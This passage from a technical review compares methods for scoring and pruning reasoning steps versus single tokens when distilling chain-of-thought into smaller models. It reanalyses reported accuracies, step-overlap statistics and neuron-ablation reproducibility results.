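A step can be essential to a later step and still have almost no direct effect on the answer's likelihood. For questions that a model must answer from a supplied passage, *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a recursive search that could find such steps. The search starts at the answer and finds the sentence in the chain whose removal raises the answer's perplexity most. It then finds the earlier sentence whose removal most raises that sentence's perplexity, and continues until it reaches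 the passage.

On the clip chain, the search would probably go from the answer to "48 + 24 = 72", then to "48/2 = 24". The division has little effect on the answer while the 72 is still there, but it should have a large effect on the addition. Like Wei and colleagues' step-level method, the search credits a step for the text it supports.

The search follows only one sentence at each stage, though the addition also needs the 48 from the first sentence. If an argument combined two separate calculations, the search would miss one of them. If the chain repeats a calculation, the search could miss both copies and move to an irrelevant sentence, and every later choice would start from there.

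Nie and colleagues used the search to test whether a model's key sentences agreed with the passage. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, only 6% of chains were free of sentences that conflicted with the passage or lacked support in it. When they checked only the key sentences, the figure was 39%. Checking fewer sentences gives fewer chances to find a fault, so this increase doesn't validate the search. If faults were independent and equally likely in every sentence, checking a random third of the sentences would also raise 6% to 39%, since 0.06^(1/3) ≈ 0.39.

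### Comparing steps and tokens directly

Cui and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues scored steps but not tokens. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* tests the effect of unit size more directly because it applied the same three criteria to both: entropy, surprisal and LLMLingua-2's estimate of which tokens to keep. It averaged each criterion over the tokens in a word or step.

None of these criteria measures the effect of deleting a unit (entropy and surprisal measure only how predictable it was), so the results can't show directly whether post-deletion likelihood works better for steps than for single tokens. The paper's text describes the two probability-based criteria as keeping predictable units, but the formulas as printed keep surprising ones.

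The clearest comparison trained Qwen2.5-7B on short chains. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Unit | Criterion | Target share kept | Mathematics | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None deleted | none | 100% | 75.3 | 40.1 |
| Token | Surprisal | 70% | 15.8 | 33.5 |
| Token | Entropy | 70% | 54.6 | 36.8 |
| Token | LLMLingua-2 | 70% | 74.1 | 39.6 |
| Step | Entropy | 70% | 74.8 | 40.8 |
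| Step | Entropy | 50% | 73.3 | 40.8 |

Entropy was a poor guide to which single tokens to delete on mathematics, but using it to delete whole steps did almost no harm. This is probably mainly because deleting a step leaves the remaining formulas intact, while deleting single tokens can turn one formula into another. One student model trained on surprisal-pruned chains wrote "2(x1)" for 2(x − 1) in its own solution and reached the wrong answer.

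An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B supports this explanation. Without pruning, the student scored 67.1% on mathematics. When the researchers used surprisal to prune tokens to a target of half the chain, accuracy fell to 33.3%. Barring the method from deleting mathematical tokens brought accuracy back to 60.8%, recovering about four-fifths of the loss. Some of that recovery may come from deleting fewer tokens overall, since only non-mathematical tokens could then be deleted.

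The collapse of the probability-based criteria shows that token-level methods have to avoid breaking formulas. Deleting whole steps largely removes that risk. The collapse doesn't imply that post-deletion likelihood fails at the token level, since greedy pruning already tends to keep mathematical symbols.

### Do the criteria find the same important steps?

The three criteria gave similar accuracy at the step level. In the Llama results, the column headings for steps and tokens appear to be swapped, since the ablation on mathematical tokens lists the "step" figures for surprisal as its token-level baseline. With the headings corrected, cutting steps to a target of half the chain gave mathematics scores of 45.0% with surprisal, 46.5% with entropy and 50.1% with LLMLingua-2.

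*When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* explains this by claiming that all three criteria preserve a shared "reasoning backbone". Its evidence is the Jaccard overlap between the sets of steps they keep, which is the number of steps in both sets divided by the number in at least one. But two methods that each keep most of a chain will overlap heavily even if they choose at random. If each independently keeps a share k of the steps, both keep about k² of them and at least one keeps about 2k − k², so

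expected overlap = k² / (2k − k²) = k / (2 − k)

The same formula, with the share deleted in place of k, gives the expected overlap between the deleted sets. The next table compares these expected overlaps with those reported for entropy and LLMLingua-2.

| Share deleted | Kept steps, reported | Kept steps, chance | Deleted steps, reported | Deleted steps, chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
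| 30% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The calculation assumes that the paper's ratios of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are the shares of a chain deleted. They can't all be shares kept, because a ratio of 0.1 would then mean deleting 90% of the chain, and the deleted sets of any two methods would overlap by at least 0.8, not 0.09.

The scores in the first row are below chance for kept steps and above chance for deleted steps, probably because the pruning rule always deletes at least one step. A five-step chain, for example, loses at least 20% of its steps. If the average loss was 15%, the chance values would be 0.74 for kept steps and 0.08 for deleted steps, close to the reported values.

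Entropy and LLMLingua-2 therefore agree about as often as random choices would. The overlaps between surprisal and LLMLingua-2 are nearly the same as those between entropy and LLMLingua-2. Entropy and surprisal agree well above chance, with an overlap of 0.70 to 0.76 between the steps they delete, as expected, since entropy is an average of surprisals.

More likely, the accuracy is similar because many steps are interchangeable as training material. Students can learn about equally well from different selections, so the choice of criterion makes little difference. The deleted steps were still useful, since all three Llama students lost 17 to 22 points on mathematics when the target was half the steps.

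Long chains give more direct evidence that steps are interchangeable. About 30% of the steps in the long chains were reflective, such as "wait" or "let me check", compared with 0.6% in the short ones. The researchers varied how many of the deleted steps were reflective while keeping the total number of deletions fixed. When they aimed to delete half the steps, varying the reflective share changed mathematics accuracy by less than a point. They concluded that long chains repeat and rephrase their main argument throughout, so the redundancy isn't limited to one type of step.

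That seems hard to reconcile with PIR, which deletes only from such classes and does better than SPIRIT on the same training set. The two results are compatible if a step's class alone is a poor guide to its importance and PIR's scores add useful information, as its comparison with random deletion suggests. But if a long chain repeats its main argument, deleting a single step has the same problem as deleting one of two copies of a number.

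### Are scores for larger units more reproducible?

A reliable ranking should stay roughly the same when someone repeats the measurement. Mishra tested this for neurons, the small units inside a model's layers, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Mishra removed neurons singly or in groups, measured how the loss on the reasoning text changed, and compared the rankings from two separate halves of the data.

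| Neurons removed together | Spearman correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

Single neurons had a median effect of 0.000024 nats, below the 0.0001 nats that Mishra estimated as the limit of numerical precision. Their ranking was therefore mostly noise, but the ranking of groups of about 100 neurons was fairly stable.

The individual effects also didn't add up to the group's effect. In 45 of 50 groups, removing all 100 neurons raised the loss, although the separate effects summed to a fall. Adding up single-token scores to score a step could be just as misleading, as with the two mentions of 24 in the clip chain. It's better to delete the whole step and measure the result.

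The figure of 100 doesn't apply to text. Mishra could average a neuron's effect over many chains because a neuron takes part in every chain, but a particular token or step belongs to only one. A comparable test for text would score the same chain under small changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the prompt before the answer, and compare the rankings for tokens, sentences and groups of sentences. Larger units would probably give steadier rankings, because the drops in likelihood from deleting them are more likely to exceed the noise. A steady ranking could still be wrong about which steps are needed, since a repeated step would get a low score every time.
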